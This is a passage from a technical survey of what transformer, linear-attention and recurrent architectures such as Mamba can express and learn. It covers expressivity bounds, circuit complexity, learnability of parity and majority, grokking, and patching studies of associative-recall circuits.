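| Full, one layer | H·d·p grows only with a power of log n |
| Log-linear (number of states grows with log n) | L·H·d²·p grows at least as fast as n |
| Linear (fixed state) | L·H·d²·p grows at least as fast as n log n |

Full attention works easily here because the matching entry only needs a higher score than the rest. If its score is higher by at least g, its attention weight is at least e^g / (e^g + n − 1), which is about 96% for 1,000 entries and a margin of 10. By comparison, one linear-attention head with d = 64 and 16-bit numbers has a state of 64 × 65 × 16 = 66,560 bits, which can hold a table of at most about 5,400 entries.

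Sparse attention divides the text into blocks of B tokens, summarises each block in one vector, and attends to individual tokens only in the blocks that seem most relevant. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses it theoretically on a task in which the model must decide, for each number in a list, whether it and some earlier number sum to a multiple of M. One full-attention head with three numbers per vector can do this. A single sparse layer needs H·d·p to grow at least in proportion to B · log n, which is about the number of bits in a block. The theorem covers only one layer, and real sparse models have many.

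The main theorem of Ye and colleagues limits what hybrids of full and linear attention can compute. Their task is a chain of L table lookups, in which each answer helps choose the entry in the next table. The prompt lists the tables in reverse order, so the model cannot work through the chain as it reads. A transformer with L + 1 full attention layers can solve the task at small size, but a hybrid with L − 1 full attention layers cannot, even with 2^(3L²) linear attention layers after each of them.

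The theorem applies only if H·d·p is at most n^(1/2^(4L+2)), so it is less damning for hybrids than it sounds. For two lookups, the exponent is 1/1,024. Even for a tiny model with one head, 64 numbers and 16 bits, n would have to be a number with more than 3,000 digits. A hybrid can also do anything that a transformer with the same number of full attention layers can, because its linear layers can pass the stream through unchanged. But the proof does establish that no number of linear layers is a general substitute for full ones.

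Letting a model write out intermediate steps helps in some cases but not others. Ye and colleagues cite a proof that a small one-layer transformer can solve the chain of lookups if it writes down each answer before looking up the next, so extra tokens can make up for missing layers. But extra tokens do not restore an entry that the state has already lost. For linear attention on the single-table task, Ye and colleagues list the same n log n requirement with or without written steps.

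### Short programs and the circuits transformers favour

Proofs about one task at a time give little sense of what an architecture finds natural. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, took a broader approach and designed a small programming language, RASP, whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. A program starts from two sequences, the tokens and their positions (`indices`). The operation `select` compares every key with every query and marks the pairs that meet a condition, like the query-key part of a head. The operation `aggregate` averages the values at the marked positions, like the output-value part. Simple calculations at a single position correspond to the MLP. In a version where each position can select only itself and earlier ones, induction takes two lines:

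```
prev   = aggregate(select(indices, indices, k == q - 1), tokens)
answer = aggregate(select(prev, tokens, k == q), tokens)
```

The first line fetches the token one step back, so `prev` is C at position 4 of the running example. In the second line, the final C selects every position where `prev` is C and retrieves the 3. (If C had occurred more than once before, the program would need a rule for choosing among the matches.) The second line uses the result of the first, so the program needs two layers with one head each. Any RASP program gives an upper limit on the layers and heads its task requires. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into the weights of a working transformer.

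RASP also suggests that transformers may have an inductive bias towards computations with short programs. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) develops this into the conjecture that a transformer trained on short inputs will tend to find a solution that also works on longer ones if the task has a short program in RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP. But a program's length depends on the language, which in turn depends on the architecture it describes. In a language for transformers with smeared keys, fetching the previous token would be a basic operation and induction would take one line.

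Transformers tend to handle longer inputs on tasks with short programs but not on other tasks, which fits the conjecture. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) accepts this pattern but doubts that a short program makes a task easy to learn, because a large transformer with random initial weights is likely to mix many computations together before any useful one stands out. Success at a task also doesn't show that the model runs the short program. According to *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024), when Weiss and colleagues trained transformers to reverse a string, the attention patterns only partly matched those of their RASP program.

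### Precision and depth matter most, with enough scratch space

Other theorists compare transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates, and often refer to two classes of problems, AC⁰ and TC⁰. AC⁰ contains the problems that AND, OR and NOT gates can solve in a fixed number of layers, with a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length. TC⁰ also allows threshold gates, which check whether more than a given number of their inputs are on. Parity, the problem of deciding whether the input has an odd number of ones, is in TC⁰ but not in AC⁰.

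Earlier results of this type often seemed to contradict each other. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) traces many of these apparent contradictions to different assumptions about numerical precision, the form of attention and whether the model may change with the input length. For example, if numbers have a fixed number of bits, a head cannot spread its attention evenly over a very long text, because every weight rounds to zero.

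Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, found that most of these differences disappear if the input is padded with filler symbols, whose positions the transformer can use for intermediate results. The number of filler symbols can be as large as some power of the input length N. With a fixed number of layers and fixed precision, such padded transformers solve exactly the problems in AC⁰. If precision grows with the logarithm of N, they solve exactly those in TC⁰. TC⁰ requires growing precision because its threshold gates involve counting, and a fixed number of bits can only represent counts up to a fixed limit.

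Beyond that point, more precision adds no expressive power. Widening the residual stream adds none either, as long as each position has at least about log N bits in total, which is enough to tell the positions apart (20 bits for a million tokens). Precision can make up for a lack of width, but not the reverse. Whether attention uses softmax or gives all its weight to the highest-scoring positions also makes no difference. Depth does add expressive power, because running the same layers repeatedly, with a number of passes that grows with log N, lets the model solve problems that correspond to deeper gate networks. Svete and colleagues therefore recommend putting extra sequential computation into depth rather than precision.

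The type of attention does not matter here, although full and linear attention differ greatly on lookup tasks. This is because both types that Svete and colleagues compare have access to every earlier token, and neither has a fixed state. Their classification is also coarse, since it treats any fixed number of layers as the same depth and growth in proportion to N as acceptable. It therefore does not distinguish one layer from two, a difference that determines whether induction requires few resources.

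The constructions are also idealised in that they rely on rounding in fixed-point arithmetic to make attention perfectly sharp. Svete and colleagues warn that the results, especially the limits on what transformers can do, may not carry over to the floating-point numbers that real models use. They also make no claim about whether transformers can learn these constructions.

Most of these theorems require a correct answer on every possible input, so they do not rule out a model that is right on nearly all the texts it will see. The bound on copying is an exception because it concerns the average over random strings, but natural text is far from random and easier to compress. Jelassi and colleagues saw the effect of this when they shuffled the words of ordinary passages. Both kinds of model copied less accurately, but Mamba's accuracy fell more, and the largest Mamba failed on every shuffled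 passage of 300 tokens. A proof that no suitable weights exist also means that training cannot find them, but training can fail to find weights that do exist, as it did on parity.

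## Which of the expressible circuits does training find?

Training uses gradient descent, which changes the weights in many small steps that each lower the loss a little. It can't find an expressible circuit if no series of such steps leads there from a random start, which is why Allen-Zhu prioritizes what an architecture can learn over what it could contain.

### The majority function

The majority function returns 1 if more than half the bits in a string are ones, and 0 otherwise. One attention head is enough to compute it. In a 2022 construction by Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith, all query and key weights are zero, so the head attends equally to every position and outputs the average bit. A classifier then checks whether the average exceeds 0.5.

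Elimadi (2026), in *What Transformers Learn When They Solve MAJORITY*, tested whether training finds this solution. The model has one layer with one attention head, no positional encoding and no MLP, and it represents each token by a single number. Two scores describe its attention, one for pairs of equal bits and one for pairs of different bits. Elimadi trained the model from 10 random starts, each time making 20 passes over 1,000 random strings.

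After training on 11-bit strings, all 10 models were right on every 301-bit test string, but none attended equally to all positions. The scores were about +0.55 for equal bits and −0.55 for different ones, so each bit gave about three times as much attention (e^1.10) to bits like itself as to different ones. Elimadi calls this "categorically different" from the hand-built solution. That seems too strong, because without positions the model's output depends only on the share of ones, and both solutions check whether that share exceeds a half. Exactly equal attention would also require a learned weight of exactly zero, which nothing in the loss rewards.

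The training examples made a bigger difference. Strings of even length can be ties, with as many ones as zeros, and Elimadi labelled these 0. The table gives accuracy on strings of 100 bits:

| Training strings | Ties | Labels 0 / 1 | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd length, random | 0% | 50 / 50 | 95.5% |
| Even length, random | about 22% | 61 / 39 | 70.9% |
| Even length, no ties | 0% | 50 / 50 | 95.8% |
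| Even length, no ties, unequal labels | 0% | 35 / 65 | 95.8% |
| Even length, extra ties | 30% | 50 / 50 | 54.5% |

Elimadi concludes that ties keep the solution from forming, because they push the attention scores in no consistent direction. Most of the numbers also fit a simpler explanation, that the ties taught the model a slightly different rule, which makes more mistakes on long strings because their share of ones is usually close to a half. A tie rate of 22% is what random 12-bit strings produce. A model that has to answer 0 for six ones and 1 for seven can put its threshold anywhere between a share of 0.50 and 0.58. With a threshold of 0.54, it makes no mistakes at length 12, but at length 100 it gets every string with 51 to 54 ones wrong. Those are 28% of random strings, so its accuracy is 72%. Accuracy did fall steadily as the test strings got longer. The run with 30% ties fits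 less well. Its accuracy of 54.5% is about what a model would score by always answering 0, so the threshold would have to be well above 0.54.

Elimadi published the study on a personal site and on the forum LessWrong. One author's post about a model with a handful of weights is weak evidence about language models, but a model this small can be checked completely, and the effect of the ties is large. The result about optimizers is weaker. Plain stochastic gradient descent did no better than chance, while Adam, a more adaptive optimizer, succeeded. But Elimadi reports no search over learning rates, so poor tuning could explain the difference.

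### When no small group of tokens gives a clue

Majority is learnable partly because each bit that is 1 makes the answer more likely to be 1. In other tasks, individual bits don't help in this way. Suppose the answer is the parity of 10 particular bits in a string of 100, and nothing marks which 10. Knowing any nine of them doesn't help predict the answer, because the tenth can still flip it. A small change in the weights that picks out some of the right bits therefore barely changes the loss, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 bits from 100.

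*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* turns this idea into a measure, the globality degree. It is the smallest k for which some set S of k input positions satisfies

I(X[S], P̂_X ; Y) ≥ 1 / n^c

for some constant c. Here n is the length of the input, X[S] stands for the tokens at those positions, P̂_X for the histogram of the whole input (how often each token occurs) and Y for the answer. The mutual information I measures how much the first two reduce uncertainty about the third. The histogram comes free because attention can easily average over all positions. Majority therefore has the lowest possible degree, since the histogram settles it, while parity over k hidden bits has degree k as long as k is at most half of n.

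In the paper's main example, the input lists the edges of a graph that forms either two loops of n points each or one loop of 2n points, and the model has to tell whether two marked points are connected. Any n − 1 edges look the same in both cases, so the degree is at least n. A GPT-2-style transformer with 10 million parameters could not learn the task in 100,000 training steps once n reached 7. On random graphs with 24 points, a transformer passed 80% accuracy after about 2,000 steps, apparently by guessing from the number of edges at each marked point. Transformers whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length can express the loop task, so their difficulty is in learning it.

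The general conjecture is that a transformer can efficiently learn to do better than guessing if and only if the degree stays constant as inputs grow. The researchers have proved only the "only if" half, for a variant with one or three loops and under idealised training from random weights. In practice, a low degree does not guarantee success. Parity over a whole string has a low degree, because the histogram gives the number of ones, but the transformers that Altabaa and colleagues trained on it failed.

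Part of the barrier comes from the architecture, because with random positional vectors, nothing in an untrained transformer favours the relevant positions. A positional encoding that marked the 10 relevant bits would probably make their parity learnable. Some other impossibility results depend more on how they model training. *Provable Failure of Language Models in Learning Majority Boolean Logic* (2025) proves that gradient training fails on majority over a hidden subset of bits, but it assumes approximate gradients whose errors hide which bits matter. Each relevant bit alone gives some information about the majority, so the theorem probably depends heavily on that assumption.

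Intermediate steps can remove the barrier. If the training data include the running parity after each bit, every step depends on only two tokens, the previous result and the next bit. The degree falls to 2, and transformers learn the task easily. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that gradient descent can teach a one-layer transformer to track changing states in this way. A model that writes out its steps can still fail to generalise. On the loop task, a model trained on paths of 6 steps failed on paths of 12. It succeeded when the researchers restricted its attention to the question and the latest step, which made each step the same small problem.

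### Shortcuts through step-by-step processes

Running parity is a simple automaton, a process that has a fixed set of states and updates its state with every input:

q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t)

Here q is the state, σ the input and δ the update rule. For parity, the states are "even" and "odd", and each 1 switches between them. A recurrent network can follow the process one step at a time, but a transformer with 12 layers cannot take 100 steps in a row. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) examined what a transformer does instead. They call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the length of the input.

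One shortcut for parity uses attention to add up the ones and the MLP to compute whether the total is odd or even. Another shortcut, which works for every automaton, merges neighbouring updates in pairs, so that eight updates become four, then two, then one, and the depth grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length. Many automata, including parity, also have shortcuts of fixed depth. The others, such as the one that tracks the order of five objects as they change places, have no fixed-depth shortcut unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, a seemingly larger class of problems.

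Training does find shortcuts. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using strings of 100 inputs. With enough layers, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new strings for every automaton, including the five-object one. Typical runs were less accurate because training was very unstable, and in some runs accuracy fell as training continued.

The shortcuts failed on unusual strings. Accuracy on parity fell as the share of ones moved away from a half, and it dropped sharply on strings longer than those in training. In training, each bit had an even chance of being a 1, and a string of 100 such bits has more than 70 ones only about once in 60,000 times. An MLP that has memorised which totals are odd therefore gets few training examples with totals that high. Shifting the positions at random during training helped but did not fix the problem, so unfamiliar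 positions were only part of the cause. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, was almost indistinguishable from the transformer on ordinary test strings but stayed perfect in both tests on unusual strings. Some attention heads appeared to be counting, although Liu and colleagues do not claim that the trained models match their theoretical constructions.

According to *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026), transformers learn to track states fairly efficiently at one fixed length but need far more data to learn several lengths, apparently because they learn a separate solution for each. Recurrent networks reuse one solution across lengths. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) reports that adding recurrence extends the range of lengths a model can handle much more than enlarging a fixed-depth transformer does. The benefit depends on how the input represents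 operations and positions, and accuracy still falls toward chance on much longer strings.

The training procedure can also keep a model from learning a shortcut. Liu and colleagues got transformers to learn the step-by-step solution by having them write out intermediate states and by biasing attention toward recent tokens. *Delayed Attention Training Improves Length Generalization in Transformer--RNN Hybrids* (2025) reports that, in a network with both attention and a recurrent part, training the attention part later prevented shortcuts and preserved state tracking, with no change to the architecture.

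### Biases that exist before training

An architecture can favour some functions before any training, simply because more settings of its weights compute them. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, measured this by giving networks random weights and no training at all. They fed each network a grid of two-dimensional inputs and drew its outputs as a grayscale image. A function that changes smoothly gives a blurry image, while a complicated one looks more like static. One of their complexity measures is the average frequency in the image, weighted by the strength f̃(k) of each frequency k:

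C = Σ f̃(k) · k / Σ f̃(k)

The other two, which use polynomials and file compression, gave similar results.

The activation function (the non-linear function inside an MLP) had a large effect on the complexity of the functions that networks computed. Networks with ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, almost always computed simple functions, whatever their depth and the size of their weights. With tanh or sine, complexity rose steeply as depth or weight size increased. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low with every activation function. Layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to zero mean and unit variance, made complexity nearly independent of weight size. Multiplying internal signals together, as attention does, raised complexity, while width had no effect.

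Transformers have components of both kinds. Teney and colleagues gave an untrained GPT-2 one random token and had it generate 100 more, repeating this for 1,000 sequences. On average, the sequences were fairly repetitive. Switching the activation function to ReLU made them simpler, while switching to tanh or sine made them more complex.

These preferences partly carry over to trained networks. On a task about remainders of sums, a ReLU network solved the version with the slowest-changing pattern, but on faster-changing versions it could fit the training examples perfectly and still get new ones wrong. Some networks with other activation functions solved every version once Teney and colleagues had tuned the scale of the signal entering each activation. Others failed even with tuning, so a suitable level of complexity is not enough. The experiments isolate architecture unusually well because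 they begin without a training set or an optimizer. But two functions can be equally complex and otherwise unrelated, so measures of complexity cannot predict which circuit a model will learn.

### Training tends to add one unit at a time

Gradient descent often learns simple solutions first and more complex ones later. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, offer one explanation for several kinds of network. A function is simple, in their sense, if the architecture can express it with few units, and what counts as a unit depends on the architecture:

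| Architecture | Unit | What increases during training |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, linear | Hidden neuron | Rank (number of independent directions) |
| Fully connected, ReLU | Hidden neuron | Number of kinks in the function |
| Convolutional | Kernel (small filter) | Number of kernels |
| Self-attention | Head | Number of heads |

The explanation involves saddles, which are points on the loss surface where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions. A wider network can copy the best one-unit solution by leaving its other units at zero. The gradient at that point is still zero, but the loss now usually falls in a direction that brings another unit into use. Training slows near this saddle and the loss plateaus, then drops quickly as the network approaches the best two-unit solution. If the task needs three units, that solution is the next saddle.

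Units join one at a time because small initial differences between them grow. Zhang and colleagues analyse attention without the softmax, where growth from small weights roughly follows v̇ = v², with the solution

v(t) = 1 / (1/v(0) − t)

If one head starts at 0.010 and another at 0.008, the first reaches 1 at t = 99, when the second is still at 0.038, so a 25% lead has grown to a factor of 26. Which head grows first depends on the random start. In linear networks the outcome depends on the data instead, because all the neurons grow fastest along the direction in which inputs and outputs are most strongly correlated. Attention therefore ends up with sparse weights, concentrated in a few heads, while linear networks end up with low-rank weights.

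This difference leads to predictions that Zhang and colleagues confirmed in simulations. Adding heads shortens the plateaus in attention, because the strongest starting heads are then closer together, but adding neurons to a linear network has little effect. Making all the correlations in the data equally strong removes the later plateaus in linear networks but only shortens those in attention.

The theory of how training moves between saddles covers only two-layer networks with very small training steps. It also requires suitable initial weights, usually small ones, because training from large random weights generally doesn't proceed in stages. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) finds that deeper networks escape the first saddle with a bias toward low rank. Full transformers also form some circuits in distinct stages, but Zhang and colleagues leave open which layers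 would add units, and when.

### Moving layer normalisation

A small architectural change can greatly affect how long training takes to find a general solution. In *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026) trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training. In this setting a transformer typically memorises the training pairs first and gets the others right only much later, a delay known as grokking. The general solution represents each number as an angle and adds the angles using trigonometric identities.

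Singh and colleagues varied where they applied layer normalisation and kept the width (128), the number of heads (four) and the optimizer settings fixed. They trained each version from five random starts for 10,000 passes over the data. Models generalised fastest with normalisation only at the input of the MLP. Normalising the inputs of both the MLP and attention came next, followed by attention alone, which was only slightly faster than no normalisation. How quickly a model fitted the training pairs did not predict how soon it would generalise.

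Three pathways account for this order:

- **MLP input.** An MLP can memorise by relying on the length of its input vector instead of its direction. To measure this shortcut, Singh and colleagues divided the vector by its length and recomputed the training loss, without training on the result. In the model without normalisation, this loss was much higher than the ordinary one during memorisation and fell as the model generalised. Part of the gap may be an artefact, since the division also gives the MLP inputs of a size it never had in training.
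- **Value input of attention.** Normalising only the vectors that the heads copy also sped up generalisation a lot, though less than normalising the MLP's input. What the heads copy becomes part of that input, so its length affects the same shortcut.
- **Query and key inputs.** Normalising only these was harmful, and the model did not generalise within 10,000 passes. Attention became concentrated on fewer positions, while the general solution has to combine both numbers.

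The delay depended on training settings as well as architecture. Models without any normalisation generalised sooner with a higher learning rate or stronger weight decay. For part of training, two models can therefore both have almost no training loss even though one has memorised the pairs and the other has learned to add.

In the main comparison, all four versions eventually developed the periodic embeddings that the angle method needs. By that measure, moving the normalisation changed when a general solution appeared but not what kind it was. Periodic embeddings are a coarse measure, though. Singh and colleagues cite work by Zhong and others in which transformers learned modular addition with one of two related algorithms, "clock" and "pizza", depending on their width and attention strength.

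## Do architectures that solve the same task use the same circuit?

On key-value lookup, transformers and Mamba models both tie each value to its key before retrieving anything. A transformer spreads the two steps over two layers, while Mamba can fit both into one because each of its layers contains a short convolution. The main evidence comes from Arora and colleagues, who trained seven architectures, including small transformers, from scratch on the same task and patched them all in the same way.

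### Seven architectures on one lookup task

The comparison includes the transformer, Mamba and five other substitutes for full attention. BaseConv is a simple gated convolution that theorists use to represent all gated convolutions. Based puts a layer of linear attention after a layer of short convolution. H3 and Hyena are older designs. DeltaNet is a fixed-state model that revises what its memory stores under a key, as Gated DeltaNet does, but its memory doesn't fade.

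Each sequence had 32 key-value pairs, a divider and one query, with keys and values from a vocabulary of 8,192. The models had two layers and a residual stream of 16 to 256 dimensions, and they trained on about 100,000 examples. Only the answer counted toward the loss. Arora and colleagues tried a range of learning rates for each design and width and kept the best result.

The transformer answered every test question correctly at widths of 32 and above. The highest average probability given to the right answer was 98.9% for Based, 90.3% for Mamba and about 85% for DeltaNet. Hyena got about 30% of answers right, and H3 nearly failed.

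To find out how the models did it, Arora and colleagues ran the patching test described earlier, corrupting the key and restoring one position at a time between the two layers. Recovery at the value's position points to induction, and recovery at the query's position to direct retrieval in the first layer. Recovery at the key's position means that the second layer still had the whole lookup to do. They scored each position by the share of the lost probability that it brought back:

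score = (p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_intact − p_corrupted)

The 64-dimensional transformer from the earlier example scores 100% at the value's position and about 1% at the query's.

Nearly every transformer scored 100% at the value's position, a sign of induction, and Based also used induction. In the best Mamba, Hyena and H3 models, recovery occurred almost entirely at the query's position, which Arora and colleagues interpreted as direct retrieval. DeltaNet also appeared to retrieve directly. Only one BaseConv model performed well enough to test, and it leaned toward induction.

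The result for Based is less informative than it looks because the architecture allows few other circuits. The first layer is a convolution that covers three tokens, so it can't carry information from a distant key-value pair to the query. It can tag a value with the key next to it, and the linear attention in the second layer can then do the lookup.

Changing the number of layers supported the distinction. The one-layer transformer failed, as the theory of one-layer attention suggests it should at this size, and so did one-layer Based. Mamba answered 96.25% of questions correctly with one layer and 91.25% with two, but the test set had only 320 questions, so the gap of 16 answers is too small to conclude that the second layer does harm. In three-layer models, Mamba and Hyena still tended to retrieve in the first layer, while attention and Based tended to retrieve in the second.

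Arora and colleagues accidentally gave every architecture positional encodings, which normally only the transformer gets, so they also trained versions without them. At width 256, removing the encodings reduced the transformer's accuracy from 100% to 5.6%, presumably because its first head needs positions to find the previous token. Most of the fixed-state models did better without the encodings.

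These results bear on both tests of whether architecture or loss better predicts a circuit. Transformers learned induction across widths and learning rates, so their circuit stayed the same while performance varied. But weaker fixed-state models recovered partly at the key's position and partly at the query's, so the division of work between layers changed with performance.

However, the architectures did not reach the same loss. An average probability of 90.3% implies a loss of at least 0.10 nats on the answer, while the transformer's loss was close to zero. The mechanisms could therefore differ partly because the transformer had fully learned the task and the other model had not.

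### A second look inside Mamba

In the first version of their paper, from May 2025, Arora and colleagues concluded that Mamba retrieves directly. In the January 2026 revision, they conclude that Mamba does implement induction, "not via the SSM [state space model], but instead via short convolutions".

Looking inside the layer changed the conclusion. A Mamba layer first applies a convolution, which mixes the vector at each position with those of the three positions before it. The state space part then writes the result into a fixed-size memory and reads from it. Both steps happen before the layer's output reaches the residual stream. If the convolution joins a key to its value and the state space part does the lookup, the answer is at the query by the end of the first layer. Patching between layers can't distinguish this two-step process from direct retrieval.

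Patching within the first layer showed that the convolution usually moves information about a key to the position of the next key. In the sequence A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C, the convolution carries both C and 3 to the position of F, and the state space part stores the association from there. This location is odd because a transformer would store the association at the position of 3. Arora and colleagues still count the mechanism as induction because one step makes the association and a later step retrieves it.

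Accuracy also depended on the length of the convolution. The model failed the task without a convolution, and accuracy jumped when the length went from 1 to 2. A convolution of length 1 covers only the current token, so length 2 is the shortest that can combine a key with its value.

Under the stricter definition, Mamba does not retrieve directly, because an earlier step ties the value to its key. Its circuit computes something similar to the transformer's, but it uses different parts and stores the result in a different place. Whether the two count as "the same circuit" depends on how much detail the comparison includes. DeltaNet's classification is based on the patches between layers, the same test that misclassified Mamba.

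Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, worked out the whole algorithm for a simplified one-layer Mamba. They removed the gates, the non-linear functions and the fading of memory, leaving a convolution of length 2 and a state space part. If every token has its own separate direction, the output at position t is

y_t = Σ_{τ ≤ t} x_τ · ⟨x_{τ−1}, x_t⟩

The inner product ⟨x_{τ−1}, x_t⟩ is 1 if the token before position τ matches the current token, and 0 otherwise. For the final C in the running example, the only match is at τ = 4, because the earlier C is at position 3. The sum therefore returns 3, the token at position 4.

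A real model can't afford a separate direction for every token. It compresses tokens into shorter vectors that are only roughly at right angles, so every stored pair adds some noise to the answer. Koren and colleagues compare this to a hash table, which stores entries under compressed versions of their keys. They estimate the probability of a correct answer as

p ≈ Φ( √(N·D / (F + N)) − √(2 ln V) )

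where D is the length of the token vectors, N is the size of the state, F is the number of pairs, V is the size of the vocabulary and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 16 pairs and a vocabulary of 1,024, the formula gives about 81% for N = D = 32 and over 99.9% for N = D = 64.

The weights of a trained simplified model matched the predicted structure almost exactly. When Koren and colleagues translated the model's memory back into vocabulary terms, they recovered a table of the pairs in the text. The formula also fitted the accuracy of trained models well, although the researchers kept the best of several random starts for each size and had to adjust a constant by hand for the full Mamba.

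The simplified model inevitably failed completely without its convolution, because its memory does not fade. That memory is a plain sum over tokens, so A 2 C 3 and C 2 A 3 produce exactly the same memory. In a full Mamba, what remains of one token depends on the tokens that follow it, so the memory reflects token order even without a convolution. The ablation is therefore poor evidence about whether a full Mamba needs one.

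### Does Mamba need its convolution?

The strongest challenge comes from *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (Okpekpe and Orvieto, 2025). They trained more than 3,000 models on a version of the task with several queries per sequence, and searched learning rates more finely than earlier studies. Transformers learned the task over a wide range of rates. Mamba's accuracy was near zero at most rates and close to perfect in a narrow range, which a coarse search can miss.

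With a well-chosen learning rate, Okpekpe and Orvieto's one-layer Mamba reached 99% accuracy, and 98% without its convolution. Their one-layer transformer went from 2% to 99% when they added a convolution before its queries, keys and values, and convolving only the keys or only the values worked as well. Both groups of experiments indicate that local mixing is enough to make one-layer lookup easy, but their results conflict on whether Mamba needs it. Okpekpe and Orvieto did not patch their models, so it is unclear what circuit replaced the convolution.

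Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, tried to settle the matter by switching one component on or off at a time. All their models had one layer, a residual stream of 32 numbers and a memory of 1,024 numbers, and had to recall values from 32 pairs. The table gives average accuracy over 10 or 20 random starts, except in the last column, which uses 5:

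| Model | No convolution | With convolution | No convolution, best of three learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 51.8% | 98.3% | 87.0% |
| Mamba-2 | 15.1% | 59.2% | 17.2% |
| RWKV-7 (a recurrent relative of DeltaNet) | 65.3% | 99.2% | – |
| RWKV-7, overwriting term switched off | 39.0% | 95.8% | – |

Adding the convolution helped every model more than any other change did, and it shrank the other differences. The term that lets RWKV-7 overwrite old entries added 26 points without a convolution and 3 points with one. Earlier comparisons of Mamba with recurrent models that lacked a convolution therefore largely reflected the effect of the convolution.

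Tuning matters too, as Okpekpe and Orvieto argued, but more for some designs than others. A better learning rate recovered most of what Gated DeltaNet had lost but did almost nothing for Mamba-2. The Mamba-2 result is weaker evidence because Boesch and Wee wrote their own version, which trained worse than the official one. With its convolution, the official version reached 86.7% at the standard learning rate and 95.5% at the best one they tried.

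Memory size could explain part of the disagreement. Boesch and Wee found that all their models solved every setting at a width of 128, so a Mamba with spare memory may succeed with a less efficient method. But memory size can't explain all of it, because Arora and colleagues also saw larger Mamba models fail without a convolution. The studies also used different numbers of queries per sequence, and each extra query gives the model another training signal. It seems that the convolution makes the circuit much easier to learn, but that nobody has yet shown it to be necessary.

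Transformers and Mamba also benefit from different kinds of growth, which fits the idea that Mamba does its lookup within a layer. Okpekpe and Orvieto trained models to copy strings, the task on which Jelassi and colleagues had found transformers far ahead. A 12-layer Mamba with 80 million parameters scored 0%. Doubling its depth, to 150 million parameters, raised its accuracy to 16%. Widening it to the same size instead raised its accuracy to 100%, matching a transformer of that size. Extra width enlarges the memory in each Mamba layer, while an extra layer gives a transformer the second step of induction, which Mamba already has.

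### When the circuit forms, and when it doesn't

Arora and colleagues compared finished models, so their results don't show how the mechanisms develop. Okpekpe and Orvieto published training curves for one-layer models. Hyena's loss and accuracy improved smoothly together. The transformer's test loss had a sudden bump partway through training, but its accuracy barely moved. Mamba's loss had a similar bump, but Mamba went on to solve the task.

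In larger transformers, this kind of bump in the loss accompanies the formation of induction heads. Okpekpe and Orvieto suggest that training pushed the one-layer transformer toward induction heads, which it could not form without a second layer. This is a guess, since they did not test for induction and many changes inside a network can produce such a bump.

Whether the circuit forms can depend on the random start. When Boesch and Wee trained DeltaNet without a convolution from 20 random starts, accuracy on 32 pairs ranged from 9% to 93%, and only four runs did well. An architecture that fails in one or two runs might succeed from other starts.

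The training examples can matter just as much. In another of their tasks, the model read only four pairs, then a long stretch of distracting tokens, then the query. Two-layer attention solved it perfectly. Every fixed-state model they tried was at chance, including a Gated DeltaNet with a convolution that could recall 32 pairs when nothing separated them from the query. They then varied the distance between the pairs and the query during training, so that some examples were easier. With this training, a version of that Gated DeltaNet that reads in both directions solved the task in 7 of 10 runs, compared with 1 of 10 when every training example had the full distance. The architecture was the same in both cases, so the lower success rate came from a failure to learn the task during training.

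### Lookup in tree-structured text

In the basic task, a value always comes right after its key, which suits a short convolution well. Natural language rarely follows this pattern. In "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by", the answer is John, but a model can't find it by looking a fixed number of words from "chicken". Arora and colleagues therefore designed a second task, Associative Treecall, in which the distance between key and value varies.

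They generated the text from a random grammar, a set of rules that replace one symbol with several. The last symbol that a rule produces is always an ordinary token, and it is the parent of everything else the rule produced. Suppose one rule turns S into X r t, and another turns X into p q. Together they produce the string

p q r t

The parent of p is q, right next to it. The parent of both q and r is t, so a model that gets the query q has to skip r to find the answer. If a token occurs more than once, the query refers to its last occurrence.

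Mamba did surprisingly well, matching or beating every other architecture at every width with a vocabulary of 20 tokens. When rules could produce up to 10 symbols, which increases the possible distances, Mamba got 92.2% of answers right at width 256, compared with 80.9% for the transformer. The transformer was slightly ahead only with a vocabulary of 8,192 and a width of 64 or less.

The mechanisms looked much the same as before. Restoring the value's position recovered most of the answer in the transformer, Based and BaseConv, while the other architectures recovered when the key's or the query's position was restored. Mamba was at least as accurate as the transformer on the small vocabulary here, so lower accuracy can't explain why it used a different mechanism. The patching results are noisier because the grammar makes some pairs more common than others, and a model can often predict the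 parent even after the key has been corrupted.

Removing Mamba's convolution had a very different effect on this task. At width 256, Mamba without it still got 93.4% right, ahead of Based at 92.2% and BaseConv at 89.7%. Restoring the value's position now recovered most of the answer. This version of Mamba had learned to tag the value in the first layer and look it up in the second, much as a transformer does.

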